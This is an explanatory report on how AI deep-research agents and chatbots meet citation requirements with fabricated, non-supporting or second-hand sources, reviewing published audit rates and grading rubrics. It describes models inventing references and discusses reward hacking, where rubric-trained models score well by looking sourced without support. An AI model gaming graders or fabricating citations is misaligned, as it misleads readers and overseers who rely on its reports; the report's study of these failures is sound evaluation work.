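# Citation requirements met with fabricated or non-supporting sources in AI research reports

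## What does a requirement to cite sources ask for, and how can a report meet it without support?

A citation requirement requires a report to cite sources, often with a minimum number or a set format. Journals, courts and employers have long imposed such requirements on people, and many people now impose them on AI systems that run on language models, which are programs that learn from a large body of text to predict and produce more of it. A language model can write a well-formed reference whether or not the source exists, so a report can meet the requirement in three ways without giving the reader proper support.

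The report may contain a fabricated citation, which refers to a work, case or page that does not exist. It may contain a non-supporting citation, where the source is real but does not back the claim attached to it. Or it may cite a second-hand source in place of the document that source describes. In that case the claim could well be true, but the reader has only someone's account of the evidence.

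### From question to cited report

Most of the reports at issue come from deep-research agents, which are AI systems that search the web in many steps and write a long report with citations. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces these agents to three tools: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a short list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet. A fetch returns the content of one page. The agent alternates between the two to build up a pool of documents, then stops and writes the report from the question and the pool. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes the same process as a loop, in which what the agent reads changes what it looks for next. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research*, the output shows some of this process in a log of searches, opened pages and searches within a page, followed by a final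 message with citations in the text.

An agent can cite a page without reading it, because a search result supplies the title and address. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant that academic groups run on their own machines. Its agent gathers about 100 candidate sources, picks 25 to 30 to read in full, and records for every citation whether it had the full text, the abstract or only a snippet. Without that record, a phrase like "synthesised from 100 sources" overstates the work if the agent had read only the abstracts of 70 of them.

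A system can also add citations after it has written the report. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the research feature of the AI assistant Claude, in which a lead agent plans the work, sends out subagents to search in parallel, and combines their findings. A separate "CitationAgent" then goes through the documents and the report to find where citations belong. Because this agent works from documents the system has already collected, it should be less likely to invent sources, but it can still match a sentence to the wrong page.

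Deep-research agents can cite a very large number of sources. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, counted about 113 web addresses per question from Google's agent and 41 from OpenAI's, compared with 3 to 24 from models that answered after a single query with search. A system that cites 113 addresses easily meets a minimum of ten sources, and few readers will open them all.

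### What the citation is for

Someone who asks for sources mainly wants a way to check the claim, but also wants a sign that the writer did some research. In *Introducing deep research*, OpenAI promised that its agent would provide "clear citations" that make the information "easy to reference and verify". When a person compiles a bibliography by hand, each entry takes some effort, so a long one is decent but far from perfect evidence of reading. A language model can produce an entry with almost no effort, which makes a long bibliography much weaker evidence. Readers may still take it as a sign of research, since Rao and colleagues write that users "treat these citations as evidence".

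OpenAI's developer guide includes a sample request for a report on the economic impact of the drug semaglutide. The instructions are to prioritize reliable sources, such as peer-reviewed research and regulatory agencies, and to "include inline citations". A reader can see at a glance whether the report has inline citations, but checking whether the agent prioritized reliable sources takes much longer.

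### Rubrics, and who applies them

Requesters and evaluators turn wishes like these into a rubric, a written list of criteria for grading a report, often with weights. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pairs 101 research prompts with rubrics of 20 to 43 criteria each. Each criterion has a weight w between −5 and 5. A weight of ±4 or ±5 marks the criterion as mandatory, and a negative weight penalises a fault. The grader gives each criterion a mark m of 1 if it is satisfied, 0.5 if it is partially satisfied and 0 if it is not. The score is the sum of w × m over all criteria, divided by the sum of the positive weights.

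Suppose a rubric gives weight 5 to answering the question and weight 3 to citing at least ten sources. A report with a good answer and ten fabricated citations scores (5 + 3) ÷ 8 = 1, while a report with the same answer and four sound citations scores 5 ÷ 8, or about 0.63. Adding a criterion with weight −5 for fabricated citations would lower the first report's score to 3 ÷ 8, but only if the grader looks up the cited works.

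So it matters who grades the report and what they can see. A person can open the source. A script (a short conventional program) can count references and test whether links open. A model judge is a language model that grades another model's output against written criteria. Evaluators like it because it can read prose and costs far less than an expert. In the scoring formula of Sharma and colleagues, the judge receives the prompt, the report and one criterion. Their rubrics include a category for the use of references, which covers whether the references "actually support claims", but the judge doesn't receive the text of those references. A judge with only these inputs has to rely on how a citation looks or on what it retains about the source from training.

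Evaluators can close that gap by checking the sources separately. In *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the further training of existing models, a judge likewise sees the full report and a single rubric item. The evaluators also retrieve, when they can, each source cited in the same paragraph as a claim, and ask a judge whether the claim follows from that source.

Rubric scores can rank finished reports, but they are also used in post-training, which turns a text predictor (a base model) into an assistant using examples, preferences or rewards. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, point out that a judge whose scores serve as the reward is in effect the reward model, so writing the rubric means specifying the goal. If the rubric leaves out part of the intended goal, training can raise a model's scores while making it worse at that goal, which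 is called reward hacking. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, applies the idea to references. A model could score well by making answers look sourced when they aren't, and the difference shows only when somebody checks. Naboulsi leaves open whether rewards cause models to fabricate.

### The ladder of checks

Five questions, in rising order of difficulty, separate these cases. Is the citation there and well formed? Does the source exist? Is it on the topic? Does it support the claim? Is it the best source for the claim? The middle three come from *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether a link works, whether the page is relevant and whether the page backs the facts, and calls these an "increasing hierarchy of verification difficulty".

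Each question applies to a claim-citation pair, which is one statement in a report together with one source cited for it. Extracting the pairs takes some judgement. Onweller and colleagues split the report into sentences and treat a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it. A single citation after five sentences therefore yields five pairs, and the cited page may support only the last sentence.

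A format check tests whether citations are present, numerous enough and well formed. It doesn't look up the sources, and a script can run it with little computation. Relying on it is risky because the citation requirement itself may change what a model writes. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) warns that a strict demand for "exactly k" references can lead a model to produce output with the right structure but little substance, instead of offering no citations and admitting uncertainty. The paper recommends scoring structure and evidence separately.

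An existence check establishes that someone can find the cited work or page. A dead web address may be stale, meaning that it once worked, or it may never have existed. Rao and colleagues tell the two apart by looking up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive has a copy, they classify the link as stale; if not, they count the address as invented. The archive is incomplete, so this method will count some real pages as invented. A live address may also lead to something other than the cited work. The human reviewers in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) have to confirm that the address opens and that what opens matches the named source.

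The exact wording of a check that cited sources exist determines how many fabricated references it allows. *FundingClaw* (2026), a paper on a system that writes grant proposals, sets out a rubric under which the grader must run and log a search for every citation item and may not give full marks without a positive match. For one item, the grader picks five key references at random and gives full marks if four are confirmed, so one of the five can be invented without lowering the score. A neighbouring item drops to zero if even one reference dated 2024 or 2025 is missing from the public databases.

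A source can be on topic without supporting the claim, and the two are easy to confuse. In an example from Leung and colleagues, a claim that a Taylor series, a way of approximating a function near a point, is a finite sum of terms cites a real calculus textbook. The textbook covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums, so the citation is on topic but fails the support check, which tests whether the cited source backs what the claim asserts. Even the model judges that helped label the team's test set blurred this distinction, disagreeing about relevance most often when a source was on the right topic but factually contradicted the claim. The reviewers in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* apply a demanding version of the support check, under which a source that backs only a nearby claim, or a paraphrase that alters the figure, does not pass.

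Judging whether a source is the best one requires knowing what other sources exist. Anthropic used a model to grade reports on whether they chose primary sources over weaker secondary ones, but human testers were the ones who noticed that early agents kept choosing content farms (sites that churn out pages to rank high in search results) over academic papers and personal blogs. OpenAI's guide gives developers a template that instructs the agent to prefer linking to the original paper over surveys and summaries. The best kind of source also depends on the claim, so a newspaper article can be an excellent source for what the newspaper printed even though it is a poor one for a trial's results.

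The criterion "cites at least ten sources" tests only format, because a grader can apply it in full without checking anything outside the report. Stricter wording may not help, since what a criterion tests depends on how the grader applies it. A grader who applies "cites at least ten peer-reviewed sources" by counting entries that look like journal articles is still checking only format, not whether the sources exist or are of good quality.

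### One claim, four citations

The following example is invented, including the trial and all four sources. A report states: "In a trial with 400 adults, a weekly phone call from a pharmacist cut missed blood-pressure tablets by 30%." Four citations follow the sentence.

One citation is a fabricated paper with a plausible title, three authors and a journal. Another is a real study of pharmacists' phone calls to people with high blood pressure. It measured whether patients collected their prescriptions but did not count missed tablets. The third is a newspaper story about the right trial that repeats the figures of 400 and 30%. The fourth is the trial's own report.

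| Question | Fabricated paper | Paper on prescriptions | Newspaper story | Trial report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it there and well formed? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the source exist? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it on the topic? | Nothing to read | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it support this claim? | Nothing to read | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is it the best source for it? | No | No | No | Yes |

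The same sentence scores four out of four on format, three on existence, three on topic, two on support and one on best source. An evaluation could report any of these scores as "citation quality". The fabricated paper fails on topic only if the grader tries to open it. A model judge that sees only the title would probably rate it highly relevant, since a model that invents a title for a claim tends to invent one that fits.

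Suppose the trial in the newspaper story lasted twelve weeks and relied on patients' own reports of missed tablets, but the journalist left out both facts. The claim fully matches the story, so it passes the support check, but a reader can't tell from the story how far to trust the 30%.

The four sources can also be graded one by one or together. *Dr.Credit* (2026), on training deep-research agents with rubric scores, has a judge do both when a claim cites several pages. Together, the four sources support the sentence because the trial report does so by itself, but two of them do not support it individually. Joint grading is fair to the claim, which needs only one good source. However, it also lets the fabricated paper go unnoticed, and a reader who looks that paper up will reasonably start to doubt the rest.

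### Wrong details on a real source

References written by people have always contained slips, such as a wrong year, a misspelt name or a wrong page number. If the report in the example dated the trial to 2023 when it came out in 2024, a reader would still find it in a minute or so. That is an error in the metadata, the descriptive details of a reference, but the work itself is real. Naboulsi counts a discrepancy as an ordinary error if the reference still points to the same work, and as a fabrication if it points to a different real one.

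Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, apply a stricter rule. They first distinguish "conventional citation mistakes" from entirely fabricated references, but their formal rule labels a reference "Fake" if even one of five fields (title, authors, address or identifier, venue, year) does not match the scholarly record. The rule allows for variant spellings of names and for changes of venue and year when a preprint becomes a journal article. It does not check page numbers.

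A real paper cited with the wrong journal name counts as an error under Naboulsi's rule and as a fake under Shi and colleagues' rule, so a team that applies the stricter rule will report more fakes from the same reports. Naboulsi's narrower definition of fabrication seems better for someone who wants to check a claim, because a reader with the right title and the wrong journal can still find the evidence. But Shi and colleagues have a point about authors, because a reference that credits a real paper to the wrong people takes credit away from those who did the work, even if it leads the reader to the right page.

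## How often do AI research tools cite sources that do not exist?

Published rates of fabricated citations range from under 1% to 95%. The low figures come from agents that look papers up in a database, and the high ones from models that have to list references from memory. Most deep-research agents search the web and cite URLs, and their rates fall in between. In a large audit from April 2026, between 3% and 13% of the URLs these tools cited had probably never existed.

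### Web addresses

Rao and colleagues ran that audit on two sets of questions. The first, DeepResearch Bench, contains 100 research tasks in Chinese and English, and its creators had already collected reports on them from 23 systems. Rao and colleagues analysed the reports from ten of these systems, all from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. Two are deep-research agents and eight are search assistants, which answer after a single query with search. The second set, ExpertQA, contains 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields, which the team put to three newer search assistants.

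The team reports 53,090 addresses for DeepResearch Bench and 168,021 for ExpertQA. The ten systems in its results account for only 23,269 of the DeepResearch Bench addresses, so the total appears to cover all the reports the benchmark's creators had collected.

A script checked whether each page was on its server and counted the address as dead if the server returned an error code other than 403, the connection failed or the request timed out. It excluded 403, which refuses access, because publishers often return that code to automated visitors. The script then looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine and classed it as stale rather than invented if the archive held a copy from any date.

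The table shows the results on DeepResearch Bench. Where a row covers several models, it gives the range.

| System | Addresses per question | Dead | Dead, no archived copy (judged invented) | Dead, archived copy (stale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's agent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 113 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI's agent | 41 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Two Gemini 2.5 search assistants | 16–24 | 5.4–5.9% | 4.6–4.8% | 0.8–1.1% |
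| Two Claude search assistants | 6–17 | 7.8–8.5% | 3.0–3.2% | 4.8–5.2% |
| Four OpenAI search assistants | 3–4 | 5.4–8.8% | 5.4–8.8% | 0% |

At these rates, a report from Google's agent contains about 15 invented web addresses, and a report from OpenAI's agent contains one or two. OpenAI's search assistants invent addresses at a higher rate than its agent, but they cite so few sources that a reader would see an invented address only once in every three to six answers.

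Rao and colleagues pool the addresses and find that the two agents invented 10.7% of theirs, against 4.8% for the eight search assistants. The difference is far too large to be chance, but I wouldn't put much weight on it as a finding about deep research in general, because Google's agent supplied 73% of the agents' addresses and the pooled figure mostly describes that system. Google's agent did much worse than Google's search assistants, while OpenAI's agent did better than all four of OpenAI's. Since the results differ between the two companies, they can't show whether searching in many steps raises the rate. Rao and colleagues suggest that Google's agent may blend patterns from several pages into a plausible new address, while OpenAI may restrict its agent to pages it has opened, but they can't confirm either idea without seeing inside the systems.

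They also conclude that citing more does not make each citation more reliable, and that the relationship is "if anything, inverse". The results support the first claim, but the second depends on Google's agent, which cited the most and had the highest rate of invented URLs. Without it, the pattern on DeepResearch Bench reverses, and the four assistants that cited the fewest URLs had the highest rates of invention. On ExpertQA, the model that cited the second most had the largest share of dead URLs. GPT-5.1 returned 46 URLs per question (8.5% dead), Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 28 (9.4% dead) and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 11 (4.2% dead).

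In the ExpertQA results, 8.2% of addresses were dead overall, and the rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Individual models varied more across fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine, where GPT-5.1's was 7.1% and Gemini's was 5.3%.

These are rates of dead addresses, though, and probably have little to do with invented sources. For ExpertQA, the script took addresses from each search tool's results, whereas for DeepResearch Bench it took them from the text of the reports. A search engine should rarely return an address that never existed, so most of the dead ExpertQA addresses probably belong to pages that have moved or that block automated visitors. Medical sites often move their pages, as Rao and colleagues point out. The differences between fields are therefore weak evidence that models invent more sources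 in medicine than in business.

### Are the rates too low or too high?

Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invented addresses as "conservative lower bounds", which would mean that the true rates are higher. Some errors in their method do make the measured rates too low, but others, including the most obvious one, make them too high.

The archive is incomplete, so some real pages count as invented, which makes the measured rate too high. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but elsewhere they wrongly say the archive's gaps make the rates too low.

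The script can also mistake a live page for a dead one. For a link-checking tool they built, Rao and colleagues opened 600 ambiguous addresses in a real browser. They found that 99% of those that had returned a "too many requests" error were not dead, and neither were 52% of those with connection errors. The main audit had treated both errors as signs of a dead page, except on Reddit, whose addresses it assumed were live. It would count a live page as invented if the page failed the test and had no archived copy.

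*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) audited the article and trial numbers that biomedical agents cite. The audit at first counted temporary refusals from the databases as missing records, which inflated the fabrication rate more than tenfold. Jeong corrected this by separating the refusals from the truly empty records and retrying the refused lookups.

But the count misses some invented addresses. An invented address may open a site's home page, or a "not found" page that the server sends with a success code, and the script would record either as live. The archive may also have saved such an error page, so that an invented address counts as stale.

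The 403 responses are harder to judge. They accounted for between 6.6% and 17.0% of the ExpertQA addresses, depending on the model, and came mostly from academic publishers. Rao and colleagues justify treating them as live by noting that 99.7% passed the browser test. But 84% of them passed because the browser met a paywall or a block on automated visitors, which doesn't show whether the article exists. An invented article number on a publisher's site could well produce the same response.

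Rao and colleagues left out 13 of the 23 systems in DeepResearch Bench, mostly because those systems had too little usable text or data. Three of the 13 had a fabrication rate of 100%, which the team took as a sign that no real web search had happened. That is a sensible reason to distrust the data, but if the team is right, users would most need to know about these excluded systems.

How much the archive's gaps matter depends on the system. Suppose, for illustration, that the archive holds two-thirds of the real pages that have since died, though nobody knows the true share for these pages. For every two stale addresses the archive catches, it would then miss one, which the method would count as invented. OpenAI's agent had 6.6% stale addresses, so about 3.3% of its addresses would be real pages that the archive never saved, nearly all of the 3.5% counted as invented. The invented share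 would fall from about 3% to 0.6% for the two Claude assistants, but only from 13.3% to 10.7% for Google's agent.

The figure for Google's agent therefore remains high, while the figures near 3% are compatible with almost no invention. The figures for OpenAI's four search assistants don't change either, because the calculation scales up the number of stale addresses and they had none. Rao and colleagues take the lack of stale addresses as a sign that these models write addresses without grounding them in search results. It could also come from the script that extracted addresses from running text, since a stray bracket at the end is enough to turn a working address into a dead one that no archive has saved.

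As a partial cross-check, a separate audit by Onweller and colleagues found that links worked more than 94% of the time for the strongest models tested. Under 6% were therefore dead, for whatever reason, which is close to the bottom of the range that Rao and colleagues found.

### References listed from memory

A bibliography reference lists a title, authors and a journal, but it may not include a URL. Researchers usually test whether such references exist by asking a model for a list and looking up each one.

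*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time in each of 40 areas of computer science, and extracted 331,809 references from the replies. A program searched for each title in a computer-science index, then in Google Scholar and then on the open web. It marked 50.3% of the references as invalid because it found no title that was more than 90% similar.

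The models differed enormously:

- DeepSeek V3.1 failed on 14% of its references, the lowest rate.
- GLM-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Max failed on 21% to 24%.
- GPT-5 failed on 51% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 59%.
- Grok 4 Fast failed on 80% and Tencent's Hunyuan on 95%, the highest rate.

The measurement looks sound. Xu and colleagues checked 400 of the failed references by hand and agreed with the program on 392, and found no mistakes among 400 that had passed. Because the program compares only titles, it would pass a reference with a real title and invented authors, so the rates may be slightly low.

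It's less clear what the rates mean for ordinary use, because the prompt strongly encourages invention. It asks for "realistic and credible references", demands an exact number of them and forbids an empty list. If the prompt demands ten references on a narrow topic and the model can recall only six real papers, it must invent four or break the instructions. Xu and colleagues describe their rates as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of what happens when someone drafts a paper. I'd treat them as evidence of what models do when they can't decline. Ordinary requests can create similar pressure, such as when a user asks for at least ten sources and the model has found only six.

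Averaged over the 13 models, the rate of invented references was 29% in computational linguistics and 80% in digital libraries. It also rose with the date on the reference, from 28% for works dated 2000 to 99% for works dated 2025, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. When Xu and colleagues repeated a request, real references tended to recur, especially famous papers, while invented ones mostly changed.

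Xu and colleagues also compared runs with and without online search and found no benefit on average, with 54.8% of references failing with search and 52.7% without. GPT-5's failure rate rose from 43% without search to 59% with it. The team accessed the models through an intermediary service and used a setting there to turn on search together with step-by-step reasoning. That setting may not have started the search tools that each company's own product uses. The result shows that turning on a search setting does not guarantee fewer failed references, but it remains unclear how well a working search tool would do.

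In *Assessing the performance of 8 AI chatbots in bibliographic reference retrieval*, Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista (2025) posed as a student working on a final-year project. They asked the free versions of eight chatbots for ten references in each of five subjects and checked all 400 by hand. Only 26.5% were correct in every detail. Another 33.8% were real but had mistakes, such as a year from the wrong edition, and 39.8% were wrong or fabricated. The study appeared in a journal in 2026, but it tested the chatbots as they were in February 2025.

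Grok and DeepSeek fabricated none of their 50 references. The rate of wrong or fabricated references was 12% for Gemini, 38% for ChatGPT, 64% for Claude, 72% for Perplexity and 100% for Copilot. Copilot reused the same ten sets of authors, years and page numbers for all five subjects and changed only the titles and journal names.

Part of the difference comes from the types of source the chatbots cited. Overall, 78% of references to journal articles were wrong or fabricated, compared with 12.9% of references to books. At least 80% of the references from Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini were books, many of them standard textbooks, while all of Copilot's were presented as journal articles. A reference to a famous organic chemistry textbook is likely to be correct, but the student may have needed a recent paper.

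Comparisons between companies need the same caution. Grok 3 fabricated nothing for the imaginary student, while Grok 4 Fast, a later model, failed on 80% of its references in the test by Xu and colleagues. The questions in the two tests differ so much that neither figure represents Grok models in general.

Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were fabricated. Better models seemed likely to solve the problem soon. People still often quote these figures, though both models are long out of date. The 51% for GPT-5 doesn't show that the problem has returned, because the later test used a different request and a stricter demand for a fixed number of references.

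### References copied from a record

A tool can avoid most fabricated citations by taking its references from existing records. *Eliot* (2026) describes several academic search tools that work this way. Consensus searches a large literature database, Scholar Labs runs its searches on Google Scholar, and Undermind searches a large collection of papers in several steps and follows citation trails. Another tool, Elicit, gathers and screens papers for systematic reviews. In each case the model chooses and summarises papers, so it rarely needs to write a title or an author's name from memory.

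The evidence that this works is consistent, though most of the tests are small. Rao and colleagues describe a 2024 comparison in which Aljamaan and colleagues scored medical chatbots on how badly they invented references. Elicit had the lowest score, 1, while ChatGPT 3.5 and Bing had the maximum, 11.

*CiteLLM* (2026) presents a system that finds references for sentences in a manuscript and compares it with ChatGPT, which had internet access. The paper reports that all of CiteLLM's references were valid, while ChatGPT often produced invalid or fabricated ones. The comparison favors CiteLLM because a reference counted as valid only if it was real and available from a public academic repository, which is where CiteLLM looks. A real book without a free copy might have counted against ChatGPT. Even so, ChatGPT fabricated some references despite having internet access and being asked for real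 ones.

*BizSage* (September 2026), a paper on a business research system of the same name, audited twenty outputs from each of several research agents. It checked every citation against Crossref, a registry of scholarly works, and people reviewed those that did not match. None of the system's 894 citations were invented, so its true rate of invented citations is probably below about 0.3%. Two competing agents had five and two invented citations, and the rest cited nothing. The developers tested their own system, so an independent repeat would be useful.

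Jeong's audit is larger and was not done to promote a system. It covered three models released in 2026 that could query ten biomedical databases while answering research questions. Together they cited 4,863 identifiers, such as PubMed article numbers, and about 35 of these (0.7%) did not exist. For DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6, 99.8% and 99.6% of identifiers, respectively, led to a real record.

GLM-5.1 reached only 84.7%, on far fewer citations. Its invented identifiers were mostly clinical trial registration numbers, which its output described as "based on training knowledge". GLM-5.1 had access to the same databases as the other two models, but access helps only if the model copies the identifier from a search result.

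### Why the rates differ so much

Gemini 2.5 Pro appears in both of the large audits, which makes the effect of the set-up easier to see, though almost everything else about the audits differs. The model failed on 59% of its references when Xu and colleagues asked it for a list. Rao and colleagues examined answers it gave with web search and judged 4.8% of its addresses to be invented.

The most important factor seems to be whether a system copies its references from material it has retrieved. Fabricated titles, numbers and addresses are rare when it does and common when it writes them itself. Having access to search doesn't reliably mean that a system copies its references. ChatGPT had internet access in the CiteLLM comparison and GLM-5.1 had ten databases, but both still made things up. A user can't easily tell from a finished report whether the model copied a reference or wrote it.

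Audits of links and audits of titles also count different failures. An invented paper title linked to a journal's home page would pass the test that Rao and colleagues used, because the link works. Their count also leaves out citations with no link. A real source whose link has since died would fail an audit of links but pass an audit of titles. Finding out how many of a report's sources are fabricated would take both kinds of audit.

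Fabrication rates also depend on what the tool is asked for. A request for organic chemistry textbooks is easy, but a request for last year's articles in a small field is close to impossible to answer without search. A study of mental-health research by Linardon and colleagues (2025) found fabrication rates of 6% for major depression and 28–29% for two less-studied conditions, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder. Jeong contrasts the 0.7% in biomedicine with a rate of almost 54% that other researchers reported for references in mathematical writing. I doubt that the difference in subject alone explains this gap, because the databases seem to have helped Jeong's agents a lot.

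The audits also differ in whether the model may give fewer sources than the user asked for. Xu and colleagues did not allow this, while Jeong's agents could answer without citing anything, and often did. GLM-5.1 included citations in only 3.9% of its answers on the main set of questions. A tool can therefore have a low fabrication rate while citing hardly any sources. Requiring a minimum number of sources prevents this, but none of these audits measured how the fabrication rate changes when the minimum rises and the question stays the same. Xu and colleagues came closest by asking for 10, 20 or 30 references. They found no consistent effect, but all their prompts demanded an exact number.

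The models in the two large audits came out in 2025 or earlier, and the companies have since replaced most of them. The smaller audits from June and September 2026 are more recent, but they cover agents with access to scholarly records, which makes it easier to avoid citing nonexistent sources. The rate for the newest general-purpose agents on the open web could now be well below 3–13%, but no audit of similar size has confirmed this.

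## How often does a real source fail to support the claim?

Non-supporting citations are much more common than fabricated ones. In audits of deep-research agents, about 10% to 60% of citations did not support the claim beside them, whereas 3% to 13% of the web addresses in the large audit of links had probably never existed. Some of the variation within the 10% to 60% range reflects real differences between products. Much of the rest comes from differences in how auditors counted, since different teams gave the same product very different scores within a few months.

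### Links that open, claims that fail

The most detailed figures for models released in 2026 come from Onweller and colleagues at the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. They ran 14 models as research agents with web search: four from OpenAI, five from Anthropic, two from Google and three open-source models. They told each agent which citation format to use and the minimum amount of searching to do. The questions came from a set of 130 drawn from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp, a test of how well agents find obscure facts on the web.

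A conventional parser, rather than a language model, picks out the claim-citation pairs, so the same report always yields the same pairs. It recognises numbered references, footnotes and links in the text, and expands a range such as 1–3 into three citations. As described in the first section, it treats a citation at the end of a passage as covering the uncited sentences before it.

Each pair receives three scores of 0 or 1:

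- The link score is 1 if the page opens and returns content. Errors, timeouts, paywalls and blocks on automated visitors all score 0.
- The topic score is 1 if a model judge decides that the page deals with the subject of the claim. The judge sees at most 5,000 characters of the page, or roughly 800 words.
- The support score, which the paper calls Fact Check, is 1 if the judge finds that the page backs the facts, numbers and dates in the claim or is consistent with them. It is 0 if the page contradicts them, omits them or leaves the judge unsure.

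| Model | Link opens | Page on topic | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For the 11 models from the three big companies, links opened at least 94% of the time and pages were on topic more than 80% of the time, but the support score ranged from 39% to 77%, with a simple average of 55%. GPT-5 Mini had the lowest support score of these 11, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest of all 14 models. A reader who clicks on a citation will therefore usually land on a page about the right subject, but a little under half the time that page won't support the sentence, so glancing at the headline isn't enough to check the citation.

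Newer models did not reliably do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 58.7%, up from 51.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2%, far below its predecessor, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2. Model size doesn't explain the ranking either, because Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, came second with 68.9%. The three open-source models often failed at an earlier stage, producing a report with valid citations in only 17% to 40% of attempts.

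Those success rates also suggest that each model was tested on 30 questions rather than 130, because every rate is a multiple of one-thirtieth (16.7%, 83.3%, 93.3% and so on). If so, the scores for Pixtral Large, the weakest open-source model, come from five reports. The big companies' models would have produced at least 25 reports each, with many pairs in each, so the gap between 39% and 77% is unlikely to be chance, but differences of a few points between neighbouring models mean little.

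The judge is the other weak point. Onweller and colleagues checked 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand while calibrating it, but they publish no agreement rate. The judge also receives each sentence without its context. A sentence like "It fell by a third the following year" is hard to confirm on its own, and the judge gives a 0 when unsure. The 5,000-character limit probably lowers the topic score slightly for long documents. The paper gives no such limit for the support score, but if the same limit applied there, any fact past the cutoff would count as missing.

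Judging sentences out of context probably makes the support scores too low, and shortened pages would too. However, the rule also passes claims that are merely "consistent" with the page, which raises the scores. The 55% figure is best read as a rough estimate under a rule that is strict about omissions.

### More searching, less support

In the main test, the company whose models cited the most tended to have the lowest support scores, and Onweller and colleagues suggest a trade-off between thoroughness and reliability. Three companies are thin evidence for this, but the researchers also tested the idea more directly by capping two models' tool calls (searches and page fetches) at seven levels from 2 to 150.

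| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claim supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claim supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The link and topic scores stayed above 92% at every level for both models. Support fell by an average of 42 percentage points (62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6), though the paper describes this as "approximately 42%". In relative terms, GPT-5.4 lost 79% of its starting score and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 28%.

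Onweller and colleagues call this information overload. A model given two pages can easily keep track of which fact came from which page, but a model given 100 may attach a fact to the wrong one. That would explain why the topic score holds up, because the wrong page is usually still about the same subject.

Part of the fall could also come from how the reports are written. An agent that searches more has more to write about, so it probably writes longer passages with more specific claims. If it still puts one citation at the end of each passage, the parser creates more pairs per citation, and the cited page has to support all the claims. Separating the two explanations would take an experiment that varies the amount of searching while holding the report's length and style fixed.

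The paper also doesn't state how many pairs each percentage is based on. A score of 78.6% requires at least 14 pairs (11 out of 14), and 80.0% requires at least five (four out of five). The three scores for GPT-5.4 at 150 calls fit a sample of 120 pairs, 20 of them supported. The true samples may be multiples of these, but if they are this small, the starting points are very imprecise. With 11 successes out of 14, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

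Without the row for two calls, Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 74% to 58%, and GPT-5.4 falls from 46% to 37% before dropping sharply at 150. That last drop fits poorly with the main test, where GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, higher than at any level above two calls in the depth experiment, even though the big companies' models made at least 73 tool calls. The evidence that support declines with more searching is fairly good, since both models show it, but the size of the decline for GPT-5.4 is very uncertain.

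### Citations and support as two matrices

A support score doesn't show whether the source that supports a claim appears elsewhere in the report, attached to another sentence. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit that can detect this. It scores answers on eight measures, which the team derived from complaints people raised in an earlier study of AI search tools.

Three measures concern the text: whether an answer to a debate question is one-sided, whether it presents that side very confidently, and what share of its statements address the question. Another three concern the sources: the share of listed sources that the answer never cites, the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports, and the share of sources needed to support the answer's statements. The remaining two, citation accuracy and citation thoroughness, come from comparing two matrices.

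Both matrices have a row for each statement and a column for each source. The citation matrix records which sources each statement cites. For the support matrix, a judge reads every source against every statement, cited or not, and records whether the source backs it. An invented answer with three statements and three sources shows how the two combine:

| | Source A | Source B | Source C |
|---|---|---|---|
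| Statement 1 | Cited, supports | Not cited, supports | Neither |
| Statement 2 | Cited, does not support | Cited, supports | Neither |
| Statement 3 | Neither | Neither | Cited, does not support |

Two of the answer's four citations point to a source that supports the statement, so citation accuracy is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. The answer cites two of the three positive cells in the support matrix, so citation thoroughness is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. No source supports statement 3, so one of the three statements is unsupported. The bad citation on statement 2 does much less harm than the one on statement 3, because statement 2 also cites a source that supports it.

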